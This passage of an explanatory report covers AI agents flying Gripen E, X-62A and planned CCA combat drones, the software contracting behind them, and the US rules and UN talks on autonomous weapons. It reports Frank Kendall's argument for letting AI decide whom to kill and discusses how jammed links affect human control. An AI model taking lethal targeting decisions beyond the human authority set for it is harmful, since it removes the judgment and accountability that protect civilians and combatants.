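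Saab has since disclosed that it also builds its own agents. By November 2026 it had been testing them on the Gripen E for about two years, so the work began before Centaur flew. The agents assessed an area, denied it to an enemy and judged battle damage, among other tasks. Singsit (2026) reports in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* that one of them has also controlled the jet in scenarios beyond visual range. In some of the earlier tests, the agent may have only advised the pilot, in which case May 28, 2025, would still be the first time an agent took control of a Gripen E.

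Nilsson told journalists in October 2026 that Saab's agents were ready for operational use and that the remaining delay depended on how soon the Swedish customer could adopt them. Nilsson thought adoption might take "months, or single digits of years". That is a wide range, and the claim of readiness comes from the company selling the agents. Still, no one involved in VENOM has described its agents as close to operational use.

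### Missile evasion on the X-62A

Lockheed Martin gave an agent on the X-62A a much narrower task, evading simulated surface-to-air missiles. The company announced on February 23, 2026, that the agent had evaded them in a project called Have Remy, run with students of the Air Force Test Pilot School. When the system detected a simulated launch, the agent took control of the jet and flew an escape maneuver while the crew stood ready to intervene, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026).

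The agent had trained for hours on billions of simulated missions. Engineers then checked it in a more detailed F-16 simulator, adjusted to match the X-62A's handling and flight controls. After a flight, they replayed the recorded data in simulation and could return an improved agent to the jet within hours. The students also developed software to measure how closely the agent's behavior in the air matched its behavior in simulation. AIR needs the same kind of measurement because its models are supposed to improve from flight data.

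Army Recognition reports that the behavior carried over consistently from simulation to the real jet across more than 100 test points. That is a larger published sample than Saab's and Helsing's three flights, and it covers violent maneuvers, where errors in a simulated aircraft matter most. But the article gives no figure for how many missiles the jet would have escaped. Because the missile was simulated, any such figure would again depend on how well the software represented a real missile.

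Have Remy tested whether an agent could react well to a threat it already knew about. The Gripen flights tested more of the earlier problem of finding and following an opponent who is also making decisions. A fighter in combat beyond visual range must do both, often at the same time.

### Competing claims to be first

Almost every one of these programs has been first at something, but only when the claim includes the right qualifications.

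| Flights | Claim that holds up | Earlier flights that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, September 2023 | First AI-flown F-16 against a human-piloted F-16 within visual range | X-62A against simulated opponents, December 2022 |
| Gripen E, May–June 2025 | First publicly confirmed flights of an agent on a front-line type of fighter beyond visual range | AFRL's agents on the X-62A against simulated opponents, December 2022 |
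| X-62A, Have Remy | First Lockheed Martin tactical agent to control the X-62A | Other developers' agents, from December 2022 |

DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) limits its claim of a "first" to combat within visual range, so it does not conflict with the Swedish flights. The Have Remy claim is even narrower, because it is a first for one company on one aircraft.

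The Gripen claim depends on what "front-line" means. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) describes the jet as production-standard, while AIN identifies the Gripen E in Saab's AI tests as an early development example. Like the VENOM F-16s, it was probably a test aircraft of a type that squadrons fly. On that comparison, Saab and Helsing were first by about 13 months, and their tests included a human-piloted opponent, unlike the July 2026 flights.

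VENOM can no longer be the first program to fly several AI-controlled jets together beyond visual range either. On October 26, 2026, two uncrewed FQ-44A jets using Shield AI's software flew coordinated air combat maneuvers in Nevada, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the jets used tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range.

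Flying a tactic in formation is easier than winning with it against pilots who are trying to deceive the agents. AIR could still be the first to show publicly how a team of agents with only an ordinary fighter's radar and warning data performs against human pilots. But DARPA would have to publish the results, and it has never released the score of the 2023 dogfights.

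## What the flights mean for the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft

DARPA plans to pass AIR's agents to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program when AIR ends, Valpiani told Aerospace America. The Air Force is already building the CCA fleet without the VENOM agents. By December 2026, the program had two aircraft in production and several companies competing to supply their software.

### Two aircraft in production

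CCA are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance among their possible missions. It also reports that Kendall, as secretary, expected a CCA to cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter.

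In 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics to build the YFQ-42A prototype and Anduril to build the YFQ-44A. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force ordered both into production, four months ahead of schedule. Observers had expected it to pick one of them that year, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Air Force Goes Split Buy* (2026). The production versions drop the "Y", which marks a prototype. Since September their official names have been the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury.

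The Air Force has announced several targets for the size of its CCA fleet. In June, Secretary Meink spoke of buying more than 150 by the end of the decade, and the service said it eventually aimed for about 1,000 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). The 1,000 figure began as a planning assumption of two CCA for each of 500 advanced fighters. In September, Meink set a new target of 500 by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026).

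The 2032 target is steep. If the Air Force has 150 aircraft at the end of 2029, reaching 500 by the end of 2032 would mean adding about 117 a year. Congress also has to fund them. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request is the first to include money for buying CCA, with $996.5 million plus $150 million for advance purchases. The House of Representatives passed a defense bill that would cut the program's research and development funding by nearly $137 million, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. That cut is slightly larger than DARPA's total investment in AIR as of July 2026.

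### Flights, missile shots and exercises

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October. The aircraft already need little human help with basic flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* describes YFQ-42As taking off and landing at the push of a button. They used *flight autonomy*, the software that keeps the aircraft flying. Separate software, called *mission autonomy*, decides how to carry out a task.

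Both types began flying with mission autonomy in February 2026. That month the Air Force also began weapons testing, first with flights carrying an inert missile to see how the aircraft handled. Testers then checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands exactly, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

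In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, the Air Force's standard medium-range air-to-air missile, from under its wing. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A fired one from its internal weapons bay in November. Both aimed at "digital" targets, which existed only as data, and Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) adds that the July missile was inert. The shots could show that a missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that the chain from operator to weapon works, but they tested tactics very little because there was no real aircraft to find or outwit.

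The Air Force has also had ordinary crews operate the prototypes. In spring 2026 its Experimental Operations Unit ran an exercise at Edwards without relying on engineers or test pilots to operate the aircraft, The Jerusalem Post reported. In a later exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the unit flew several sorties, worked with crewed aircraft and practiced simulated scenarios. The Air Force's operational test center observed that exercise under a new process meant to supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", as the center's commander, Brig. Gen. Jesse Friedel, put it.

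By September an FQ-42A was flying alongside crewed fighters, but real trials of teamwork were still ahead, according to *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026). Both types were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. The Air Force has said it will release only "limited details" afterward.

Most of this record comes from the Air Force and its suppliers, and the government's independent reviewers have published little to check it against. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, individually assesses 12 Air Force programs, but not CCA. *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, covers the year to September 2025, before flights with mission autonomy began in February 2026.

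### Software sold separately

Traditionally, the company that builds a combat aircraft also controls its software, which makes it hard for the Air Force to switch suppliers. For CCA, the Air Force buys the mission autonomy software under separate contracts. It can do this because it owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a common standard for connecting mission autonomy to an aircraft.

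A-GRA works somewhat like a standard plug. Each supplier and each aircraft maker builds to it once, so three suppliers and two aircraft require five pieces of work, where they could otherwise require six custom connections. With six suppliers and eight aircraft designs, it would take 14 pieces of work instead of 48 connections. The Air Force could reach eight designs fairly soon, since it may take up to six forward in Increment 2, the next round of CCA (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next*).

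In June 2026 the Air Force admitted six companies to a six-year contract pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It is paying three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to compete in the first of two six-month phases. It plans to choose a primary supplier for the first CCA by summer 2027, but it can buy licenses from any company in the pool at any time during the six years.

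The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software gives crews a useful combat capability, judged partly by operators' feedback. This gives suppliers a reason to keep improving the software after they win a contract. It could also favor software that is pleasant to work with over software that wins difficult fights, unless operators see how it performs in those fights.

Anduril makes one of the two aircraft and is competing to supply the software for both, including the one made by its rival, General Atomics. General Atomics can still sell licenses through the pool but received no money for the first phase.

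The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* quotes Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the service's fighter programs, as saying the work with A-GRA would let the Air Force deploy the best algorithms "on any A-GRA compliant platform". In the flights behind that statement, Collins's software ran on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's ran on the YFQ-44A. This is good evidence that each aircraft can accept software from a company other than its manufacturer. To show that one program can move between aircraft, the Air Force would have to swap the two programs and compare the results.

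Even a successful swap would prove only part of what Helfrich has in mind, because two aircraft that follow the same standard will both accept the command "turn left at 6 g" but may not turn equally well.

### Moving an agent from an F-16 to a CCA

Moving an agent from the VENOM F-16s to a CCA would involve larger differences between aircraft than moving one between the two CCA. DARPA has not published a procedure for the transfer, but the work required would depend largely on those differences.

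To move an agent from the F-16 to an uncrewed aircraft, engineers would first decide which part of it to keep. ACE's agents learned to move an F-16's stick, rudder and throttle, and those movements would be of little use in a jet with different controls and weight. Decisions such as which opponent to attack or when to turn back are more likely to carry over. The transfer would be easier with an agent built in separate layers, like Lockheed Martin's in 2020, because engineers could replace the policies that fly the jet and retrain the selector that chooses among them. If the agent is a single network, its tactics and stick movements may be impossible to separate.

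The FQ-42A and FQ-44A already have flight autonomy that could take over the lower layer. They also take off, fly to the fight and land on their own, tasks that the safety pilot handles in VENOM. The agent's narrow range of skills is therefore less of a problem than it seems in an F-16.

Next, engineers would convert the agent's inputs and outputs to the A-GRA format. If the VENOM kit already uses that format, this step could be short. Otherwise, they would need conversion software and tests for the kinds of errors that VENOM's own software checks covered, such as a wrong unit or a late message.

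The tactics themselves would then need retraining, because a good decision depends on what the aircraft can do. Suppose an agent has learned in an F-16 to escape missiles by reversing course in a level 7 g turn, and engineers move it to a drone limited to 4 g. By the turn-rate formula used for Kendall's flight, a half-turn takes a time of

$$t = \frac{\pi v}{g\sqrt{n^2-1}},$$

where $v$ is the speed and $n$ the load in g's. The drone also has a smaller radar. For radars of the same frequency and sensitivity, the greatest range at which they detect a given target varies as

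$$R \propto (P A^2)^{1/4},$$

where $P$ is the transmitted power and $A$ the area of the antenna. The area counts twice because the antenna both sends the signal and collects the echo. In this example, the drone has half the power and half the area.

| Illustrative values | F-16 | Drone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Turn limit | 7 g | 4 g |
| Time to reverse course at 300 m/s | 14 s | 25 s |
| Distance a 1,000 m/s missile flies in that time | 14 km | 25 km |
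| Range at which the radar detects an opponent | 100 km | 59 km |

In the F-16, an agent that begins its escape turn when the missile is 18 kilometers away would finish four seconds before the missile arrived. If the same agent were flying the drone, the missile would arrive about seven seconds before the turn was finished. In the drone, the agent would also detect an approaching opponent later, losing more than a minute of warning at a closing speed of 600 meters per second.

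Even if every command in this example passed through A-GRA correctly, the agent would still lose the aircraft. To fix this, engineers would have to retrain the agent in a simulator that models the drone's turning, sensors and delays. Starting from the F-16 agent instead of an untrained network might save time, but nobody has published how much.

The reward may also need to change, because losing an uncrewed aircraft is less serious. Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance of destroying an opponent, worth 10 points, and a 30 percent chance of losing the agent's own aircraft. If that loss subtracts 30 points, the attack is worth $6 - 9 = -3$ on average and the agent should hold back. If it subtracts 10 points, in line with Kendall's estimate of a third of the price, the attack is worth $6 - 3 = 3$ and the agent should attack. The real gap should be wider, since 30 points for a crewed jet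 leaves out the pilot's life. An agent trained to protect an F-16 could therefore be too cautious for a CCA, even if it flew the new aircraft perfectly.

CCA agents must also take orders from a pilot in another aircraft. In one test, an F-35 pilot used a satellite link to send maneuvers and new coordinates to an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone that stands in for CCA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reports that the drone sent back its position, altitude and speed. An agent from VENOM would have to learn what to do when such an order arrives late, conflicts with the aircraft's sensor data or never arrives.

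The last step is to retest the agent. Engineers can run the old and new versions through the same simulated fights, but they need many fights to tell a real change in performance from chance. If the agent won 80 of 100 fights in the F-16 and 70 of 100 in the drone, the drop could be due to chance. With those same win rates over 1,000 fights each, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop. Engineers would then have to repeat the hardware tests and check the aircraft's automatic limits before flying, because a command that is safe for an F-16 may be unsafe for the drone.

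A pilot on board a VENOM F-16 can take over when the AI agent makes an error, but the same error on a CCA could end in a crash. For example, one takeover in every 50 flights might be tolerable at Eglin. If 150 CCA each flew once a week, the same rate would produce three such errors a week with no pilot on board to correct them. Before transferring the agents to CCA, engineers would therefore need to treat every takeover in VENOM's flight records as a failure and find an automatic way to prevent it.

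### The case for VENOM

VENOM's strongest advantage for CCA is that an agent can make mistakes against skilled opponents in a real fighter, with a pilot ready to save the aircraft. The suppliers' software has flown beyond-visual-range tactics, but the Air Force has published no results for it against human pilots trying to deceive it. If AIR reaches its later tests, those tests should expose weaknesses that a formation flight or a shot at a digital target would not reveal.

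The Air Force has also used another stand-in, the MQ-20 drone, to develop the CCA concept for more than five years. The MQ-20 is better than the F-16 for practicing how to control an uncrewed aircraft from a fighter. But it can't turn or accelerate like an F-16, so it is poorly suited to testing what an agent does in a hard fight.

AIR also costs little compared with the CCA program it might improve. DARPA's $132 million for AIR is about 1.5 percent of the roughly $8.9 billion that the Air Force planned to spend on CCA research and development over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service in early 2025. Finding even one fault in an F-16 that would otherwise have caused the loss of several CCA might justify a good part of AIR's cost.

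VENOM's flight data is a further benefit, at least for a few years. The Air Force expects to do much of the training for CCA virtually, which saves wear on the aircraft but produces fewer real flights to learn from. Six VENOM jets each flying twice a week would make about 52 flights a month. A fleet of 52 CCA could match that if each flew once a month, so VENOM would lose its advantage in quantity well before the CCA fleet reached 150. VENOM's recordings could still be valuable after that, because a pilot on board can explain what the agent should have done.

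The Congressional Research Service describes a project with three converted F-16s, apparently VENOM, as a way to teach pilots how autonomous software behaves and to reduce risk for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program. Its account is less reliable on timing than on purpose, because its January 2025 text describes the tests in the past tense, about 17 months before the first modified jet flew.

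Pilots will need to repeat this kind of practice. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects to study how changes in the suppliers' software affect both the CCA and the "quarterback," the pilot who directs them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that this is one reason for putting the aircraft in exercises. An update that makes a CCA attack sooner may still surprise its human partner, even if it performs better in every simulation. VENOM pilots could find such surprises early because they sit in the aircraft while the agent flies it.

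GAO's general advice also supports keeping AIR separate. It found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which often delayed them. GAO recommended that fast-track programs start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. Teams of agents that fight beyond visual range under jamming are still immature. Developing them in F-16s lets CCA begin with simpler software and add the agents later if they work.

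### Too late for the first aircraft?

The schedules leave little room for AIR to influence the first choice of software.

| Time | CCA | AIR and VENOM |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | First six-month software phase due to end; Emerald Flag | No VENOM dogfight announced |
| May 2027 | Concept work for Increment 2 could end | Tests under way |
| By summer 2027 | Air Force chooses a primary software supplier | Tests under way |
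| August 2027 to August 2028 | Production continues | Planned period for reaching flights with several jets |
| Mid-2032 | Six-year software contracts end | AIR's planned term long over |

The Air Force will probably have chosen its supplier before AIR flies several jets together, even if those flights happen at the early end of AIR's date range. Results from single F-16s could still inform that choice, but they would provide little evidence about teamwork, the main skill AIR is supposed to add.

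The primary supplier will then have advantages unrelated to the quality of its agents. Crews will know how its software behaves, and its engineers will have data from real CCA. A-GRA makes it technically easier to replace that supplier, but a replacement would still require retraining pilots and repeating tests. *AI Pilots, Names, Missiles, and Engines*, from the market research firm Forecast International, calls CCA one of the Air Force's fastest-moving programs. At that speed, the suppliers gain more experience each month that a newcomer lacks.

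Some AIR contractors also have an easier contractual route into the fleet than others. Lockheed Martin, which announced a $4.6 million AIR contract in November 2024, is in the six-company software pool, so the Air Force already has a way to buy mission software that the company develops from that work. EpiSci, PhysicsAI and BAE Systems, three other AIR contractors, are not in the pool, so the Air Force could not buy their software from them through the existing arrangement, even after a successful test in an F-16. They could license an agent to a company in the pool, or the Air Force could open another contract.

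The aircraft's equipment sets another limit. By the time AIR ends, factories will have built many CCA with a particular radar, computer and set of radios. A software update cannot enlarge an antenna, and an agent that needs more computing power than the aircraft has may not run on it. Increment 2 offers a better opportunity to design for such needs. But *USAF Fighters PAE* (McDonald, 2026) quotes Helfrich as saying that companies were already refining the attributes of those designs in summer 2026, so AIR's most relevant results may also come too late for the early decisions there.

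These objections are convincing for the software that will fly first, but much weaker for the fleet as a whole. If the Air Force meets its targets, about 350 more CCA will follow the first 150, most of them probably after AIR ends. The software contracts run for almost four years beyond August 2028, and older aircraft can also receive new software.

DARPA's earlier ACE program gives a rough idea of how long autonomy software takes to get from test flights to a CCA. Shield AI's agents flew on the X-62A under ACE in December 2022. The company's mission autonomy first flew on a YFQ-44A, a CCA prototype, three years and two months later, on February 24, 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026). At the same pace, software from the July 2026 VENOM flights would reach a CCA in about September 2029. This is only one example, and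 the CCA software may share little code with the agent that flew the dogfights. But it suggests that a company can carry DARPA's work into the fleet in its own product, through the engineers and methods it gained, without a formal handover.

This makes indirect influence more likely than the direct transfer Valpiani described. According to Shephard, the results should "inform" existing and future programs, including CCA. For example, a list of the ways agents lose when opponents jam their radar would help all six suppliers, regardless of who built those agents. To make that possible, DARPA would have to share the failures as well as the successes, at least with companies cleared to see them.

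### No published plan to automate the F-16 fleet

Valpiani said the agents are destined for CCA, and the Congressional Research Service also treats the converted F-16s as preparation for CCA. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published a plan to let AI fly the F-16s already in service. DARPA's reference to "standard operational fleet aircraft" could suggest such a plan, but "operational" describes only the type of aircraft the agents flew.

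The Air Force's spending plans also suggest that if AI takes over some F-16 sorties, it will most likely fly them in a different aircraft. The Air Force wants nearly $1 billion to begin buying new uncrewed jets in fiscal 2027. *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* (Ryan, 2026) reports that these jets will take on missions that crewed fighters now fly.

Converting F-16s for the same job would also make limited sense. A converted F-16 that carried a pilot would still risk a life and be limited by what the human body can withstand. Removing the pilot would leave the Air Force with an old airframe built around an empty cockpit, and the jet would need automatic takeoff, landing and emergency handling, which VENOM leaves to the pilot. The QF-16 target drones show that engineers can fly an F-16 with no one on board, but not that it would be a better combat drone than a jet designed for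 the purpose.

The Air Force could one day put parts of an agent into ordinary F-16s to help the pilot, perhaps by suggesting when to turn away from a missile or by flying the jet while the pilot directs several CCA. VENOM would be a natural place to test this, and the unchanged core software would make that easier. But using an agent in ordinary F-16s would need a separate decision, budget and safety approval, and the July 2026 flights did not commit the Air Force to any of them.

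## Who decides to fire

An AI agent can fly a jet and choose its tactics without deciding to use a weapon. Coverage of VENOM often treats flying, tactics and the decision to fire as one ability. Flying means moving the controls to make, say, a 6 g turn. Tactics means choosing when to turn and which opponent to turn toward. Deciding to fire means judging that a particular aircraft is a lawful target and that now is the time to destroy it.

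As of early December 2026, no published report or announcement described an agent releasing a live weapon from a VENOM jet, and Valpiani mentions only simulated missiles in the plans for the test campaign. On the Gripen E, the agent signaled when the pilot should fire. The CCA prototypes fired missiles in 2026, but only at digital targets.

However, an agent that launches a simulated missile in a practice fight already chooses its target and when to fire. To do the same in war, it would need only a live missile and permission, so the rules on permission matter well before anyone arms an agent.

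### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Air Force calls its CCA semi-autonomous and says that people direct them. In everyday language, that could describe any aircraft that flies itself but takes orders. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses the word more narrowly. Its published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the targets:

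- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage.
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

People routinely confuse these terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

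A specific group can be one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a certain model. Once an operator has selected the group, the software may track the targets, rank them and time the shot. A CCA's category would therefore depend on which orders its designers build it to accept.

| Order the CCA can accept | Probable category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack these four aircraft | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
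| Attack any enemy fighter in this area | Autonomous | Required |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at the pilot's jet, unless told to stop | Operator-supervised | Not required |

A CCA that could accept the order to attack any enemy fighter would need the review even if pilots never gave that order.

Under the directive's main standard, every such weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to send an autonomous weapon. Breaking Defense reported that when the Pentagon released the text, an official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

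Autonomous weapons normally need approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. Each time, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise break off or get the operator's input. They also check the risk to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, lawyers must review the weapon, and testers must try it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.

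Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these senior reviews. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles, or weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The exemptions for defensive weapons cover attacks on "materiel", or equipment, which clearly includes an incoming missile but less clearly a fighter with a pilot inside. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews, but not the standard of human judgment.

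The reviews probably do not apply to VENOM yet, because the directive does not cover unarmed platforms and AIR is still research. They would apply if AIR's agents were used on an armed CCA that could select its own targets. After that, a new version of the software would need another review if its algorithms differed "substantially" from the approved ones, but the directive does not say how to measure this. Engineers on the X-62A could retrain an agent overnight. If agents on an armed aircraft were retrained as often, someone would have to decide each time whether the changes required another review.

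### The pending revision

The directive did not change in 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders a new version within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year afterward. By late September the government had published no new version, according to Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

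The memorandum calls for AI that is controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not call for a person to approve each attack. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable the AI its forces depend on, or materially change it without approval. This requirement presumably covers the companies that license software for CCA.

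*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research group CSIS, proposes that the new version count software as a weapon system if it can select and attack targets through the machines it commands. This would suit CCA, because the Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. Officials would then have to approve the agent itself, rather than treat it as one part of each aircraft that carries it. Congress may also set rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step.

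### Kendall's case for letting AI decide

In July 2026, Kendall published *Lethal Autonomy*, a book on the subject. At the Mitchell Institute on July 16, he argued that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, people should "let the AI do it". Stassis reports that Kendall added a condition: "you got to be confident of that."

In Stassis's fuller account in Military Times, Kendall said the machine must start out better than a person at their best. He also wanted specific rules for the software, tests that it follows them, and plenty of practice for its operators. He said simulations could show whether the operators' interventions were necessary. His reasons were partly humanitarian. An AI is never afraid or tired, and he thought many Americans would rather have a robot than a police officer stop them in traffic, because the robot's makers can program it not to shoot.

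Kendall calls himself a human rights attorney who favors effective arms control, but he does not think a ban on autonomous weapons would work. In a book excerpt, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), he argues that there is no clear line between permitted and forbidden automation in the functions leading up to an attack, such as detecting a target and planning the shot. The decision to fire is a clear line, but in a modern weapon the trigger is a switch, usually a digital one. A country could promise that a person would always close the switch and secretly let software close it. To catch this, inspectors would need detailed designs and access that no major power would grant.

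Kendall would instead hold people responsible for what their weapons do. Designers, testers, buyers, commanders and political leaders would have a legal duty to make sure a weapon complies with the law of armed conflict. A named official might certify that it does, much as officials now certify that an aircraft is safe to fly. He also suggests a stricter limit on civilian harm when a machine decides to fire.

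The argument about the switch is convincing as far as inspection goes, since a missile launch looks the same from outside whether a person or the software ordered it. But Kendall's alternative has a similar weakness. After a wrongful attack, investigators would need the software, its records and its test history to decide who was responsible, and a government that refuses inspectors could turn away investigators too. Governments can still investigate their own forces and follow a rule that outsiders cannot verify, as the Pentagon is supposed to do with Directive 3000.09.

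### Law, accountability and dignity

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by allowing their use only against targets that are military by nature and only where no civilians are present.

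A fighter jet is by nature a military target, so the ICRC's proposals might allow an autonomous air-to-air weapon within such limits. Predictability would be the larger obstacle, because testers have seen the agents behave unexpectedly and nobody can simply read the rule a neural network follows.

The legal objection is that an attacker must not only identify an enemy but also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which depends on the circumstances. Shooting down a fighter may be as easy over a city as over the sea, for example, but over the city the wreckage could kill people. The Lockheed Martin agent's reward was based on hits and did not account for what lay below. Engineers could add a penalty for firing over a city, but they would have to decide in advance how many civilian lives a given military advantage is worth.

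The objection about accountability concerns attacks that nobody intended. An agent might mistake an airliner for a bomber because of a combination of signals its programmer did not foresee, and attack a target the pilot did not choose. Kendall proposes strict liability in some cases, meaning that a person or organization would be responsible even without proof of fault. That works well for compensation but less well for criminal punishment, because courts usually consider what the accused intended or should have foreseen. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, proposes organizing human involvement around certification, authority, restriction and accountability. The first three can take effect before the weapon fires, when people still have time to think.

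The objection from dignity is that no machine, however accurate, should decide that a person will die. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, calls the wider problem "digital dehumanisation" on the page of its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. Kendall replies on moral grounds that he sees no good reason to prefer that humans kill and die in war when machines could take over.

The objection from dignity is somewhat weaker in air combat, because a pilot firing beyond visual range also fires at a symbol on a display. The pilot still knows that the symbol may stand for a person, and can refuse to shoot. The objection hardly applies when two uncrewed aircraft fight each other.

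### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

An expert group met in Geneva in September 2026 to finish a text. Xinhua, citing the Washington Post, reports that US and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed from it on the last day. The safeguards would have required AI weapons to work predictably and reliably, and people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

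The Pentagon's directive has similar provisions. The United States may have opposed the wording because it could not revise a treaty at will, as it can its own policy.

The treaty's review conference followed on November 16–20 and ran into the early hours of November 21. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). One proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), "protocol" became "instrument", "negotiate" became "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed.

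The conference agreed that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia. Løvold, who favors a treaty, also blames both, but in his account of the last night he names only Russia as refusing the word "negotiate". The United States' role in weakening the earlier drafts is clearer than its role in the final refusal.

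### Whether a person has time to decide

In a gun fight, a pilot in another aircraft often could not approve each shot in time. If two jets meet head-on, each flying at 500 miles per hour, they are within the range used in the 2020 contest for only 1.7 seconds. Asking the pilot and getting a reply could easily take longer.

But the pilot can decide before the pass that the other jet is an enemy and let the agent choose when to fire. The directive already treats such a weapon as semi-autonomous. So the lack of time is a good argument for letting software choose when to fire, but a much weaker one for letting it choose the target.

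Beyond visual range, a pilot has more time to decide. If sensors detect an opponent at 100 kilometers, the agent's planned launch range is 60, and the aircraft close at 600 meters per second, the pilot has about 67 seconds. That is enough to consider one target, but if eight requests arrive at once and each takes 15 seconds, the pilot can answer only four in time. The pilot could approve a whole enemy flight in one decision, but would then give each aircraft less thought. Under that pressure, a pilot might also approve every request, in which case having a person involved would add little judgment.

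The directive's exemptions for supervised weapons make the most sense for defense against missiles, which leaves the least time to decide. A missile has nobody on board, and a delay of a few seconds could kill the pilot.

### When the enemy jams the data link

CSIS describes the continuous link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. A CCA that loses its link could fly home, hold its fire, continue attacking the targets its pilot had selected, or select new ones. Only a CCA that can select new targets itself would be an autonomous weapon under the directive.

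Continuing against the selected targets is a safe compromise only if the aircraft is still following the same ones. Suppose jamming also hides an opponent from the radar for a minute. At 300 meters per second, the opponent could be anywhere within 18 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 1,000 square kilometers. If the CCA then detects two aircraft there, either could be the one the pilot meant, and by choosing between them the CCA would in effect be selecting a target. A permission that expired after ten seconds without radar contact would limit the area to about 28 square kilometers, but it would also let more enemies escape.

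The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must allow for. A weapon that cannot complete its attack as intended must stop or get further input from the operator, and if the link is down it can only stop. Jamming also weakens the case for exempting supervised weapons from review, because a supervisor needs a working link to stop the weapon.

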